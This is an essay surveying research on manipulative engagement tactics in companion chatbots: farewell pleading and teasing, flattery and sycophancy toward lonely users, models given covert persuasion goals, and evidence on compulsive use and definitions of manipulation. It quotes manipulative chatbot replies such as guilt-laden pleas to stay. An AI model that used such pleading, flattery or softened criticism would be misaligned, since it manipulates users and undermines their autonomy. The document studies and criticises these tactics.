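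An app's buttons can pressure users to stay, just as its messages can. According to 404 Media, researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology found that a companion app called Cute AI begs users to stay and then offers two choices, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly", so users have to call themselves cruel to leave. The researchers also criticised a ChatGPT pop-up that suggests taking a break, because its options are to keep chatting or to say that the reminder was helpful. This is a much milder case. The pop-up's fault is clumsy wording, and it interrupts a long session, which a company interested only in engagement wouldn't do.

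The experiments have obvious limits. The participants took part for the money, and they said goodbye because a message told them that their required time was up. Someone with a bus to catch might ignore a reply that works on someone with a few minutes to spare. The researchers capped the extra time at ten minutes and didn't track anyone into the next day, so the results don't show whether such replies bring people back or put them off. The results are good evidence that one sentence can delay a departure by a minute or so.

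### What a company risks

De Freitas and colleagues ran a last experiment to test whether these tactics could backfire. They showed 1,137 people a goodbye to a fictional app, followed by one of the replies, and asked for ratings out of 100. The average intention to stop using the app was 45.6 after a neutral reply, 70.0 when the companion said it needed the user, and 73.8 when it grabbed them. Both of these manipulative replies also made people more inclined to say the company deserved to be sued.

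The "one more thing" line, by contrast, did not measurably increase the intention to leave, which was 43.0, slightly below the neutral figure. Participants still rated the line as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They were reacting to a single exchange with an invented product, so real customers might behave differently. But if the results are roughly right, a company that cares about its reputation has a reason to drop the pleading and no reason to drop the teasing, which keeps people talking longest. Users' complaints would then be a poor guide to which tactics influence them most.

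In a summary for a webinar in April 2026, De Freitas and colleagues added that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intention to manipulate. This gives some support to Fogg's hope that people who know the tactics can resist them. Knowing the tactics would help most with hooks that users can recognise, but an effective hook is hard to recognise because it sounds like an afterthought.

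### Company

Companion chatbots can suggest that they care at any point in a conversation, not only when a user says goodbye. Replika's advertising promises "friendship". 404 Media reports that when researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology asked one of Meta's chatbots whether it would keep a secret, it answered, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul." Whatever a user types still goes to the company. The chatbot's promise invites users to confide in it as they would in a friend. Joshi and colleagues argue that such cues influence even users who know they are talking to software, because people follow habits like returning a kindness without first judging what the other party is.

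The best-known attempt to measure this in general-purpose models is *DarkBench*, a set of 660 test prompts. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sent the prompts to 14 models from 2024 or earlier and had other language models judge the replies. They reported dark patterns in 48% of all replies and in 77% of replies in the "user retention" category.

That second figure measures something different from the farewell audit. The prompts in this category came from imaginary users who asked for friendship, such as one who had had a terrible day and "could really use a friend right now". A reply counted as a dark pattern if it tried to foster a sense of friendship. When asked to talk every day, Meta's Llama 3 70B said it would be delighted. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus said it enjoyed nice conversations but couldn't commit to daily ones because its role was to help many people. Claude's answer is more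 honest about what it can offer, but it's hard to see Llama's as a trick when the user had asked for that.

The overall figure includes replies that have little to do with holding anyone's attention. Some changed the meaning of a sentence the user wanted corrected, and others supplied harmful text on request, such as an essay in favour of starvation diets. The choice of judge also made a large difference. The published headline figures match GPT-4o's scores, but when Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the same replies, the overall rate fell from 48% to 32%, and the rate for friendship from 77% to 49%.

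Differences between models are more trustworthy, because the judges broadly agreed on them. Kran and colleagues also tested whether models present themselves as having a human-like personality or experiences, by asking questions such as how they handle stress. By GPT-4o's count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 1% of replies and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B in 76%. A gap that wide suggests that developers can make this behavior more or less common, whatever the models learned from human text.

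### Approval

Flattery is harder to notice than pleading. Shi and colleagues showed 34 regular chatbot users, all under 30, eleven pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral in each pair, and asked whether anything seemed manipulative or deceptive. Thirty-one participants objected when a chatbot playing a Disney princess turned sexual with a 14-year-old, and 31 noticed unrequested product recommendations. Only 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 19 noticed needless length or follow-up questions. People tend not to question why a chatbot is being nice because they expect it to be.

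In the flattery example, the chatbot estimated the user's IQ. One participant who knew little about AI admitted they would have believed they were in the top 1–2%. Some participants liked the manipulative version even after recognising it, and one described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". The sample is small, and the paper's overall recognition rate of 82.9% is inconsistent with its average of about 7.5 patterns out of 11. The ordering still seems believable, because crude manipulation is easier to notice than flattery, which looks like politeness.

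A chatbot can give approval by leaving out criticism as well as by praising. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, measured this with 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They gave each post to seven models in two ways, first asking the model to comment on the narrator's actions as if the narrator were somebody else, and then sending the post as a user's own message.

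In one example, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, says nothing and pushes the jury towards a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when asked about "the narrator", but told the juror only that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. Across all the posts, the models dropped between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of their critical verdicts when talking to the person concerned. Changes in the other direction were much rarer.

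Some of that drop may have an innocent cause. The first version came with an instruction to evaluate and the second didn't, so a model might have withheld its opinion because it was asked for one less directly. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in the next step of the experiment by keeping the user's message the same and adding a note that the user had recently been feeling, for instance, lonely. A chatbot with a memory feature might store a similar note about someone.

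Loneliness raised the share of dropped criticism by 12.9 percentage points on average, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Nearly any mention of feelings made the models more lenient. Joy had an effect too, so they weren't responding only to vulnerability. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most sensitive, with increases of 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted little to a background note but much more when users mentioned their distress in the conversation, so a developer who tested only one of these cases could miss the problem.

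In a second set of posts, people defended unpopular opinions. Models that had disagreed with an opinion almost never switched to full agreement when they answered the user, but those that had partly agreed often did. Llama 3.3 70B turned 39.5% of its partial agreements into full agreement. When the user was sad or lonely, the models more often took no position, which Li and colleagues call evasive sycophancy. Users can easily mistake this for balance and may never learn that the same model would have disagreed with a stranger.

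A tactful friend also goes easier on someone who is lonely, but would usually still find a way to say that hiding a grudge from a court is wrong. The juror got sympathy instead. The experiment used single replies and didn't measure whether softer answers keep people talking, so the connection with engagement is an inference. Mentioning loneliness weakened the criticism most, which is troubling because loneliness is often why people turn to companion apps.

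### Newer models and the instruction to manipulate

Tests of more recent models are larger but not much easier to interpret. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) expands the earlier set to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and tests nearly 40 models. Its main warning is about how models that reason step by step display that reasoning, which has more to do with transparency than with attention.

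In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 four-turn conversations each. They scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, for a maximum of 150. Four models averaged above 30: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are strong models, but GPT-5.4 is about as strong and scored lower, so stronger models aren't necessarily more manipulative. When simulated users sought emotional support, the models relied most on flattering feedback and encouraging dependence.

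Yue and colleagues gave each model an objective hidden from the user, so these scores don't describe how the models normally behave. They are closer to a measure of what happens when a company writes a bad instruction. GPT-4o also both played the user and judged the conversations, so no human users were involved.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study with human participants. Google DeepMind researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some talked with Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, while others read cards that argued for one side. The researchers gave the model a covert goal of winning people over. In one version they told it to use specific manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone and didn't mention manipulation.

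In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when the model was instructed to use them. Without those instructions, 8.8% did. The model still had a side to argue for in both cases, so 8.8% should not be taken as the rate in everyday use. But the result shows that a goal can be enough to produce some manipulation even when nobody requests it, which is consistent with what happens when companies train for engagement.

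More manipulative cues didn't reliably increase the model's influence. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but the version with manipulative instructions did no better than the other. It did better on some measures for investments and supplements. Akbulut and colleagues also compared individual conversations and found that people were less likely to adopt the model's position when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it maligned opponents. These are correlations, and a model may well appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

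In *CogManip*, by contrast, emotional blackmail was the strategy most strongly associated with simulated users giving in. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the human result is closer to what happened with Jessie, whose pleading gained less time than any other manipulative line and annoyed a fair number of people. Language models that play users may be easier to guilt-trip than people are. If so, tests with simulated users will overestimate the effect of the pleading that people find creepy, and may underestimate subtler tactics. Akbulut and colleagues didn't test companionship or romance, where a plea might come from a chatbot the user has grown fond of.

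## Why people keep using what they no longer enjoy

A well-placed line can keep someone in a chat for another minute, but it doesn't explain why they open the app again the next night, or why some people do so after deciding to stop. Compulsive use is use that a person continues despite a considered wish to stop or cut down. Psychologists and economists have found several reasons why people might return to a product they don't enjoy. These findings challenge the obvious defence of an engaging product, which is that people wouldn't come back if they didn't enjoy it.

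### Wanting without liking

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review the evidence that the brain produces the urge to get something and the pleasure of having it in different ways. They call the urge "wanting" and the pleasure liking. The quotation marks distinguish an urge triggered by a cue, such as the sight of a cigarette packet, from a considered desire, such as wanting to learn Spanish.

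The idea came from a failed prediction. In the 1980s most researchers, including these two, thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes, much as human babies do, so they expected rats without dopamine to stop. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in two key brain areas never ate or drank on their own, but they still licked their lips when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. They liked the sugar but didn't "want" it. According to the theory, the opposite happens in addiction. Repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive to reminders of the drug, so they "want" it more without liking it more.

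According to Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitization theory, addiction makes "wanting" a drug grow out of proportion to liking it, whether or not liking declines. People often take the theory to mean that addicts stop enjoying the drug, and Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame because a figure in their original 1993 paper showed liking in decline. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high. Someone could therefore have a problem with a companion app while still enjoying every chat, and becoming bored with the app isn't necessarily a sign of one.

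People can keep seeking something they barely enjoy. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose and another for salt water. They said that both were worthless and that they were pressing the two buttons equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

Robinson and Berridge developed their theory for drugs and present no evidence about chatbots. They now think that some people become sensitised without taking drugs, and cite brain scans in which compulsive gamblers react strongly to gambling cues. But even with heroin, by their figures, only 25–40% of the people who try it become addicted, so the theory would lead us to expect trouble only in a susceptible minority of chatbot users.

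### Unpredictable rewards, habit and the pull of the present

Uncertainty can strengthen "wanting". Rats find a cue that predicts food half the time more attractive than one that predicts it every time, and Robinson and Berridge suggest that this helps explain gambling. Chatbot replies are also uncertain, since the same message can get a dull reply or a wonderful one, and a retry button lets the user try again. But unlike a slot machine, a good chatbot gives a decent result most of the time. The comparison is plausible, but the evidence comes from animals and gamblers and doesn't test it on chatbot users.

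People can act out of habit without feeling any urge. Robinson and Berridge retell an old story about a man who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. Finishing an apple had become his cue to light up, and he had done so without noticing. Someone who opens a companion app whenever they get into bed may also be responding to a cue without noticing.

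Robinson and Berridge doubt that habit explains much addiction, because people with drug addictions show great ingenuity in finding money and dealers, which takes deliberate thought. Opening a chatbot that is already on the phone doesn't, so habit may explain more of its use. But habit doesn't explain well why someone would delete the app, think about it all afternoon and then reinstall it.

People also tend to give extra weight to whatever is available now. On Sunday, a person may want to be asleep by eleven on Monday. At eleven on Monday, they would rather read one more reply than sleep, and by Tuesday morning they wish they had gone to bed on time. They may have enjoyed the chat throughout but spent longer on it than they would have chosen in advance.

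### Planning 20 minutes and using 50

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, put habit and self-control into one economic model. Let x be the time someone spends on an app in a given period and s the stock of habit they have built up from past use. The stock in the next period is

s(next) = ρ(s + x)

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much carries over. The larger the stock, the more the person wants to use the app. Let u be the benefit of using it, as the person judges it beforehand. When the moment comes, they choose as if the benefit were

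u + γx

and γ measures temptation. If γ is zero, people do what they would have planned. If it is above zero, they do more. They may also misjudge their own γ. Someone who expects no temptation is surprised every evening, while someone who sees it coming might pay for a tool that stops them.

Suppose a person would choose in advance to spend 20 minutes a day on an app. Suppose also that their actual daily use is a fixed 10 minutes, plus half of their daily average over the previous three weeks from habit, plus 15 minutes from temptation.

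| Period | Basic use | Habit | Temptation | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Weeks 1–3 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Weeks 4–6 | 10 | 17.5 | 15 | 42.5 |
| Weeks 7–9 | 10 | 21.25 | 15 | 46.25 |
| In the long run | 10 | 25 | 15 | 50 |

Fifteen minutes of unwanted use caused by temptation grow into thirty, because each period's excess strengthens the next period's habit. The "half" is close to Allcott and colleagues' estimate for real phone users once all the later effects are included.

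Participants in the study underestimated temptation by about a quarter. If the person in the example did the same, they would expect to spend about 46 minutes on the app tomorrow while still wishing it were 20. Telling them how long they spend on it would therefore not help very much, because they more or less know.

### What happened when people could set limits

Allcott and colleagues tested the model in 2020 on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. An app recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which came to 153 minutes a day at the start. The economists call this social media use, although people also use browsers for other things.

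To measure habit, they paid a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the following three weeks for 12 minutes less. That the difference outlasted the payments suggests that use depends partly on habit.

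To measure self-control, researchers gave a random 60% of participants an optional tool for setting daily limits on their own apps, with any change taking effect the next day. In the last three weeks, 78% of them still had limits tight enough to restrict their use, and over twelve weeks the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep it for another three weeks. It is hard to explain why they would pay to use their apps less if time spent simply showed how much they enjoyed them.

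According to the model, self-control problems account for 48 of the 153 minutes, or 31%, about double the 16% reduction observed with the limits. The extra comes from habit, as in the example, and is the weakest part of the estimate. If habit works as the model assumes, the limits should have reduced use by more and more as old habits faded, but their effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people's motivation may have declined. They also assumed that the limits removed all temptation, although many participants could override them after a short delay, which would make the estimate too low. The 31% is a reasonable extrapolation from the observed reduction.

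Participants also varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for roughly a quarter of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

People can overuse a product and still benefit from it. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) puts the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States. It compares this with estimates that individual platforms give their American users benefits worth from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. The participants were adults in the first months of the pandemic, mostly scrolling through feeds, so none of these figures applies directly to chatbots.

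### A month of talking to a chatbot

The best evidence on chatbots is the trial by Kirk and colleagues, who asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

Each participant talked to one of five versions of the same open model, Llama 3.1 70B. One version was unaltered, and the researchers made the other four by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They used thousands of paired replies, one friendly and one distant, to find a pattern of changes that pushed the model towards the friendly reply. Adding this pattern, at two strengths, made the model relationship-seeking, meaning that it acted as if it had a personality and feelings and tried to build a bond with the user. Subtracting it, also at two strengths, made the model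 cold and formal. Unlike written instructions, these changes held up when users asked the chatbot to behave differently.

People were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, with a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. Memory made little difference to most results.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the others.

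The moderately relationship-seeking version was the most appealing, and the strongest one put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that each year's models were more relationship-seeking than the last. The typical 2025 model fell between the unaltered version and the most appealing one. A company that chooses models by first impressions will probably overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly one a month later.

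Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed with the sentence "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it to measure wanting. It was 6.04 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose in every group over the month, somewhat faster with the friendlier versions, but most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People who had talked to a relationship-seeking version also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.83 points higher, an effect that was not detectable after a single session.

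To measure behaviour as well as feelings, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% chose to do it. Their average sadness score was 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left straight away. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after one session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

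This is weaker evidence for the effect of design than it first appears. Taken together, the relationship-seeking versions did not get reliably more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to that version felt worse about it afterwards. Some people may have said goodbye only out of politeness.

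The friendly versions did not improve people's health either. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. Emotional health was the same with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions to within about 0.05 standard deviations, a very small margin, and social health did not clearly differ. People's mood was 2.5 points better straight after a conversation with a friendly version, but this advantage shrank over the month.

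The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who debated policy. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, while the policy group was a little better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the personal group missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed, though the comparison with the one-session group was again not randomized.

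Using a friendly chatbot for a month had no measurable benefit or harm for people's health compared with using a cold one. However, participants used the chatbots for ten minutes a day, much less than the hours some people spend with companion apps.

### Dependence, or novelty wearing off?

Six points out of a hundred is a modest difference, and people can feel sad when something ends without being dependent on it, as they do after a good holiday. "Wanting" in Robinson and Berridge's sense is an urge that reminders trigger, which a weekly question about sadness doesn't measure. The trial also couldn't detect compulsive use, because the researchers decided when people talked and paid them £12 an hour to do it.

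Kirk and colleagues also sorted individual participants by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness at stopping had risen or fallen. Both had risen in 45.2% of people. Another 23.0% were sadder to stop but liked the AI less, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of dependency forming. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers counted any change, however small, and a quarter of participants would have landed in this group if both measures had moved at random.

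The randomised comparison between versions is more informative. About 4 more people in every 100 showed the pattern with a relationship-seeking version than with a relationship-avoiding one. The difference was larger, at about 9 more in every 100, when comparing people who discussed personal topics with a friendly version to those who debated policy with a cold one.

People may also have an innocent reason to keep using an AI they enjoy less, since novelty wears off in good friendships and marriages too, while people become more attached. Kirk and colleagues reply that a healthy relationship replaces the lost excitement with something else, such as a growing sense of being understood. In the trial, participants' sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the friendlier versions.

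This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle the matter. Averaged over the month, people still felt about 10 points better understood by the friendly versions. People might also tire of twenty short conversations with a human stranger on topics from a fixed menu. A friendly manner seems to create some attachment that neither enjoyment nor better health explains, and for most people the effect over a month seems small.

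Researchers could run a more direct test, modelled on the social media experiment, by offering regular users of a companion app a daily limit that they couldn't easily override and recording how many accepted it, kept it and would pay for it. This would show whether people were using the app more than they wanted to, which a sadness rating can't show.

### People who say they are addicted

Some users are sure they have a problem. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use. The researchers think most of this addiction arises because users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort, which they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon.

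The study found three types. The most common, with 125 cases, was escapist roleplay, in which people become absorbed in stories and characters they create with the chatbot. Many of them already had trouble with excessive daydreaming. Another 86 involved pseudosocial companions, where users become attached to the chatbot as a friend or partner, often out of loneliness. Only 13 were epistemic rabbit holes, in which people can't stop asking questions and tell themselves they are being productive. The other posts did not clearly fit any type.

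Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots taking over the person's thoughts or behaviour. About a third described conflict with work, school or other parts of life, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. One person wrote, in the researchers' paraphrase, "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it," and two had dreamed about relapsing.

These accounts are moving, and they describe compulsive use much more directly than the trial could. But they can't show how common it is, because the researchers searched for posts about addiction. They also coded the posts with a standard list of addiction symptoms, so the symptoms they found were likely to match the addiction literature. Shen and colleagues say that they provide evidence for chatbot addiction as a distinct phenomenon. The accounts do show that some people suffer and struggle to stop, but not that the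 cause is a new disorder rather than loneliness or daydreaming that has found a new outlet.

The types differ in how strongly they suggest manipulation. A pleading farewell might help keep someone who treats the chatbot as a partner from leaving, and some posters complained of emotional pressure. Character.AI's account-deletion screen, for instance, warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared". But the largest group seemed to stay because the chatbot would write any story they asked for, and giving people what they ask for isn't obviously manipulation.

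The methods that helped people stop are consistent with this. Thirteen posts called simply quitting helpful and 15 called it unhelpful. Among the role-players, 18 of 19 posts called substitutes such as writing, drawing or gaming helpful. Spending more time with real people helped all four of the companion users who reported trying it and none of the three role-players. The numbers are tiny, but it makes sense that people miss different things when they stop.

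### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Economists and psychiatrists use the word "addiction" differently. Allcott and colleagues define it as habit formation combined with self-control problems, so a person can be slightly addicted to something that takes ten minutes a day more than they would like. Psychiatrists look for serious loss of control and damage to the person's life. The DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but does not recognise social media addiction.

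Video games are the nearest precedent. The DSM-5 lists nine criteria for internet gaming disorder, including preoccupation, loss of control and lying about how much one plays. A diagnosis requires at least five within twelve months, but the DSM-5 includes the disorder only as a condition that needs further research. The World Health Organization went further and made gaming disorder a diagnosis in the ICD-11, its classification of diseases. The patient must have impaired control over gaming, give it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and keep playing despite the harm, usually for a year.

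Critics think the evidence does not yet support talk of chatbot addiction. Víctor Ciudad-Fernández, Cora von Hammerstein and Joël Billieux argued in 2025 that people are not becoming "AIholic". According to Shen and colleagues, the three argue that there is too little evidence that heavy users suffer bad consequences or stop functioning normally. The critics worry that researchers will treat ordinary enthusiasm as an illness.

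Research on phones shows how easily ordinary use can be classed as addiction. Allcott and colleagues used a questionnaire adapted from established addiction scales, and 84% of their participants often or always showed at least one sign of moderate addiction, such as checking the phone on waking or using it to relax before sleep. With so many people showing a sign, the questionnaire mostly measures how people live with phones. Only 19% thought that their phone made their life worse.

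Tolerance normally means needing more of something to get the same effect. Shen and colleagues didn't find this in the posts they studied, but people did describe opening more chats and using chatbots for more purposes. The researchers suggest that tolerance might take this form instead, and point out that gamers, too, rarely describe it as needing more time. That may be right, but people who find a tool useful also tend to find more uses for it, so wider use may not be a sign of tolerance.

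The gaming criteria offer a sensible way to tell the cases apart. Someone who writes stories with a chatbot for three hours every evening, sleeps well, does their job and sees their friends has a hobby. Someone who spends an hour a day on it, has repeatedly tried to stop and is failing at school may need help. Judging by hours alone would misclassify both. The critics are right that researchers haven't yet established how many people are like the second person, but the Reddit posts strongly suggest that some are.

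Even the word "compulsive" is disputed, since some theorists hold that drug use is always a choice. Robinson and Berridge agree that addiction isn't compulsion in the sense of Aristotle's example, a man carried off by the wind, because people with addictions respond to threats and rewards and often resist. They compare it to the hunger of a starving person, who may refuse food once or many times but probably not every time. Few chatbot users can feel an urge that strong, but the case against manipulative design doesn't require it. If a company makes its product harder to put down than its users would choose, those users have a complaint whether or not a doctor would diagnose them, though how far the design undermines their consent depends on what autonomy requires.

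## What makes an influence manipulative

A company can make a chatbot hard to put down by manipulating its users, or just by making it very good at telling stories. Distinguishing the two requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Two of the farewell replies that De Freitas and colleagues collected help to compare the proposed definitions. The tease, which kept people talking longest in their experiment, is "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The plea is "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

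### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Many AI researchers still hold a similar view. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, describes manipulation as often covert.

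The view works best for influences that people discover only afterwards, if at all. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertising. If a company did use it that way, a teenager would see an advert while feeling insecure and not know why it had appeared then.

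The tease counts as manipulation on this view as long as the user takes it for an afterthought. The plea hardly counts, because anyone can see that the chatbot is using guilt to make them stay. Some philosophers define manipulation by hidden motives, and the plea could count on that definition because the company's interest in keeping the user is still hidden. But most people would call a child's nagging for a new phone manipulative, even though the child hides neither the method nor the motive.

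The standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden is an open guilt trip. In a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Mike tells his daughter Janice, "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" until she cancels her trip to New York. Janice may know what he is doing. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has tried to hide the tactic and failed. They say that, strictly speaking, manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of it.

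Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that under this definition, whether Mike manipulated Janice depends on how perceptive she is. If she had seen through him by luck, he would not have manipulated her, though he did and said the same things. The definition also suggests that victims could have prevented the manipulation by paying more attention. Governments might then educate users when they ought to be regulating companies.

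### People who notice flattery and respond to it anyway

According to Susser and colleagues, people who learn that someone is influencing them can take that influence into account when making decisions. Flattery is a good test of this claim because it is easy to warn people about.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner above the chat saying that the chatbot was AI. A third saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and wellbeing.

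Telling people that they were talking to AI made no detectable difference. The two warnings about flattery lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect, but did not make people feel less understood or cared for. People's belief that they had been in the right fell by only 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance, and their willingness to apologise or make amends barely changed.

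The title of the paper is a little too strong for these numbers. A fall of 0.09 is not very different from 0.11, even though only the larger is statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, and they could rule out an effect that large in only one of the four relevant comparisons. Everyone also talked to the same flattering chatbot, so the evidence that it influences people at all comes from earlier studies. Still, the warnings stayed on the screen for the whole conversation and helped a little at best.

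A defender of the hidden-influence view could say that a general warning isn't enough, since someone may know that a chatbot flatters people but not notice when it flatters them. This is fair, but the definition also requires that people couldn't easily become aware of the influence, and with a banner over the chat they easily could.

Some users notice when a chatbot flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Users detected ChatGPT's flattery by proposing deliberately bad business ideas, rewording the same question, or comparing its answers with another chatbot's. Some could then disregard it, including one who had learned to skip the compliments and start reading at the answer. But another described coming to accept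 the flattery out of loneliness while regarding it as manipulation, and others valued the reassurance and sought it out.

These posts show that a person can recognise flattery and still want it. They can't show how many users notice flattery, because the researchers found them by searching for words related to it. Marketing research from 2010, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, also found that flattery still influences people who recognise it as insincere. Hiding an influence probably makes it more effective, but an influence doesn't seem to stop being manipulative once the person has spotted it.

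### Trickery, pressure and mistakes

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that beliefs fall short if they are false, and emotions fall short if they don't suit the situation. Attention falls short if too much of it goes to something that hardly matters to the decision. Barnhill's version adds that falling short is typically not in the person's interest. Shakespeare's Iago is the best case for this view, since he fills Othello with false beliefs and unjustified jealousy.

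The plea is clearly trickery. The chatbot does not exist solely for this user, because the same software is talking to many other people, so a user who feels guilty about going to bed is feeling guilt that the situation doesn't call for. Whether the tease is trickery depends on what comes next. It is not a trick if the chatbot points out that tomorrow's interview is at nine and not at ten, but it is if the chatbot offers a selfie that it never took. A remark that is true but dull falls in between, since the user gave it more attention than it deserved.

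Emotional blackmail is harder to explain as trickery. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a terrible cook, Mark, who tells his wife Carola, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." If he means it, she believes nothing false and her alarm is appropriate.

Mark is putting pressure on Carola, and some philosophers think of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early example in a 1986 book on informed consent. A doctor makes it clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best but agrees anyway, to stay on good terms. The patient could refuse, so this isn't coercion, but refusing would be awkward.

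The plea makes leaving awkward in this way. The tease exerts very little pressure, perhaps only the feeling that it is slightly rude to walk off while someone is still talking. Iago is a counterexample to the view that all manipulation works by pressure, because he puts none on Othello when he leaves a handkerchief where it will make him suspicious. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore say only that it is one kind of manipulation.

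Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain why we use one word for both. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) adds the practical objection that a remedy for one kind may do nothing about another. A disclaimer might expose a hidden influence but wouldn't make an awkward refusal easier.

In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle suggests that trickery and pressure both work by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure produces an akratic choice, one that goes against the person's better judgement. For example, a parent who thinks a new phone is a bad idea may give in to nagging.

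This mistake account suits chatbots well. If a user has decided to be asleep by eleven but reads the tease and stays until midnight, they have made a mistake of this kind, even if everything the chatbot told them was true and amusing. The plea can work either way, by making the user believe that the chatbot needs them or by wearing them down.

Faden and colleagues' patient is a difficulty for the view that manipulation involves a mistake. A patient who judges that the doctor's goodwill is worth more than avoiding the drug may well be right. In that case the patient has made no mistake, but the doctor still seems to have been manipulative. Similarly, a user who answers the AI's plea to stay with one more polite goodbye has lost a few seconds but done nothing foolish.

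### Reasons, carelessness and clusters

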